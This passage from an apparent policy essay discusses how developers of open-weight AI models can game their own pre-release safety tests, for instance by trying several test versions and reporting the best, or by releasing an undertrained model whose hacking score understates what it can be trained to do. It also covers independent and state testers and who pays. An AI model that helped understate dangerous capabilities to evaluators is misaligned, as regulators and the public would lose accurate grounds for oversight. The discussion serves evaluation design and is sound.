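A developer that runs its own tests can influence the result without falsifying anything. It can give the model too little time, phrase questions awkwardly, or choose a benchmark on which a rival does especially well. Suppose a model belongs in L2, but each version of a test has a 30% chance of putting it in L1. A developer that tries five independent versions and reports the most favourable result has an 83% chance of reporting L1.

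The developer can also publish an unfinished model, which may do badly on hacking tasks because it has not been trained to work through long tasks with software tools. If outsiders can supply that training cheaply, the score on release day understates what the model can be trained to do. Besides turning off the server filters, evaluators would need to retrain the model as a capable attacker might, which OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

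Developers should therefore commit to the tests and the reference models in advance and report every attempt. Outside testers also need protection from the customer's influence. Concordia AI's contract with DeepSeek is a reasonable start. They agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, Concordia designed the tests, and DeepSeek could not veto the findings. But DeepSeek still chose the tester and could choose a different one next time. A regulator could remove that influence by assigning testers at random from an approved list.

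Open weights make cheating easier to discover, because outsiders can rerun the tests on the published model. DeepSeek's promised statements in model cards would give them specific claims to check. Outsiders would discover the cheating only after release, too late to prevent the harm, but a developer that expected to be caught would have more reason to avoid false claims.

### Retreating to hosted access

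A developer that finds the safety requirements for release too expensive can keep its weights private. The requirements should have this effect when a model fails a serious test. But if the model is safe and the developer only wants to avoid the cost of testing, researchers and customers go without the weights for no good reason.

Under DeepSeek's policy, the strictest rules apply when a model matches the leading closed ones. A company with such a model also has the strongest commercial reason to charge for access, so it could withhold the weights for profit and say it did so for safety. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which reason was the real one. The company should publish enough of its test results for them to judge, with dangerous details removed. If it applies weaker standards to its paid service than to the downloadable weights, it should also explain how the service's filters account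 for the difference.

A gate could discourage this retreat by applying similar capability tests to hosted models. The developer would then pay for most of the testing either way. Publishing would add only the extra tests for open weights, so *T* in the earlier formula would be much smaller.

### Who pays for the tests

A rule that required a full set of safety tests before any open release would leave such releases mainly to large companies, because universities could not afford the tests. If the tests cost $500,000, they would add 0.25% to the cost of a $200 million training run. For a university group that had spent $100,000 adapting a published model, they would cost five times as much as the project itself. The rule would also make it harder for outsiders to check the companies' work.

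Most small developers should not need the full tests. A cheap screening test could show whether a model was near the best open ones in a dangerous domain, and only models that were would need the full tests. A developer who had only compressed a model to fit a laptop could rely on the original developer's results, but one who had trained it on thousands of hacking exercises could not. An exemption based only on the developer's size would be a mistake, because a small group can make a strong open model much more dangerous with a little further training.

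The state could pay to assess academic models that do come close. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. State evaluators would not depend on developers for their next contract, and they could use classified information about real attacks. They could also charge large companies and test university models for free.

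The number of open-weight developers makes it harder to assess every model before release. If each assessment occupied one team for 22 days, as long as CAISI took to assess GLM-5.2 after its release, the team could complete about 17 a year, and several releases in the same month would create a queue. A fixed deadline protects developers from an indefinite wait, but if models are approved automatically when it passes, an understaffed agency will let untested models through. The agency could instead hire an approved private tester when its own teams were busy. The government would pay for tests of small developers' models, and large developers would pay for their own.

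State testers can have their own biases. A government may be lenient with a national champion, or harsh with a foreign rival whose models its own companies want banned. Publishing the methods and letting a second institute rerun some of the tests would make such bias harder to hide, though a foreign institute could rerun them before release only if the developer agreed.
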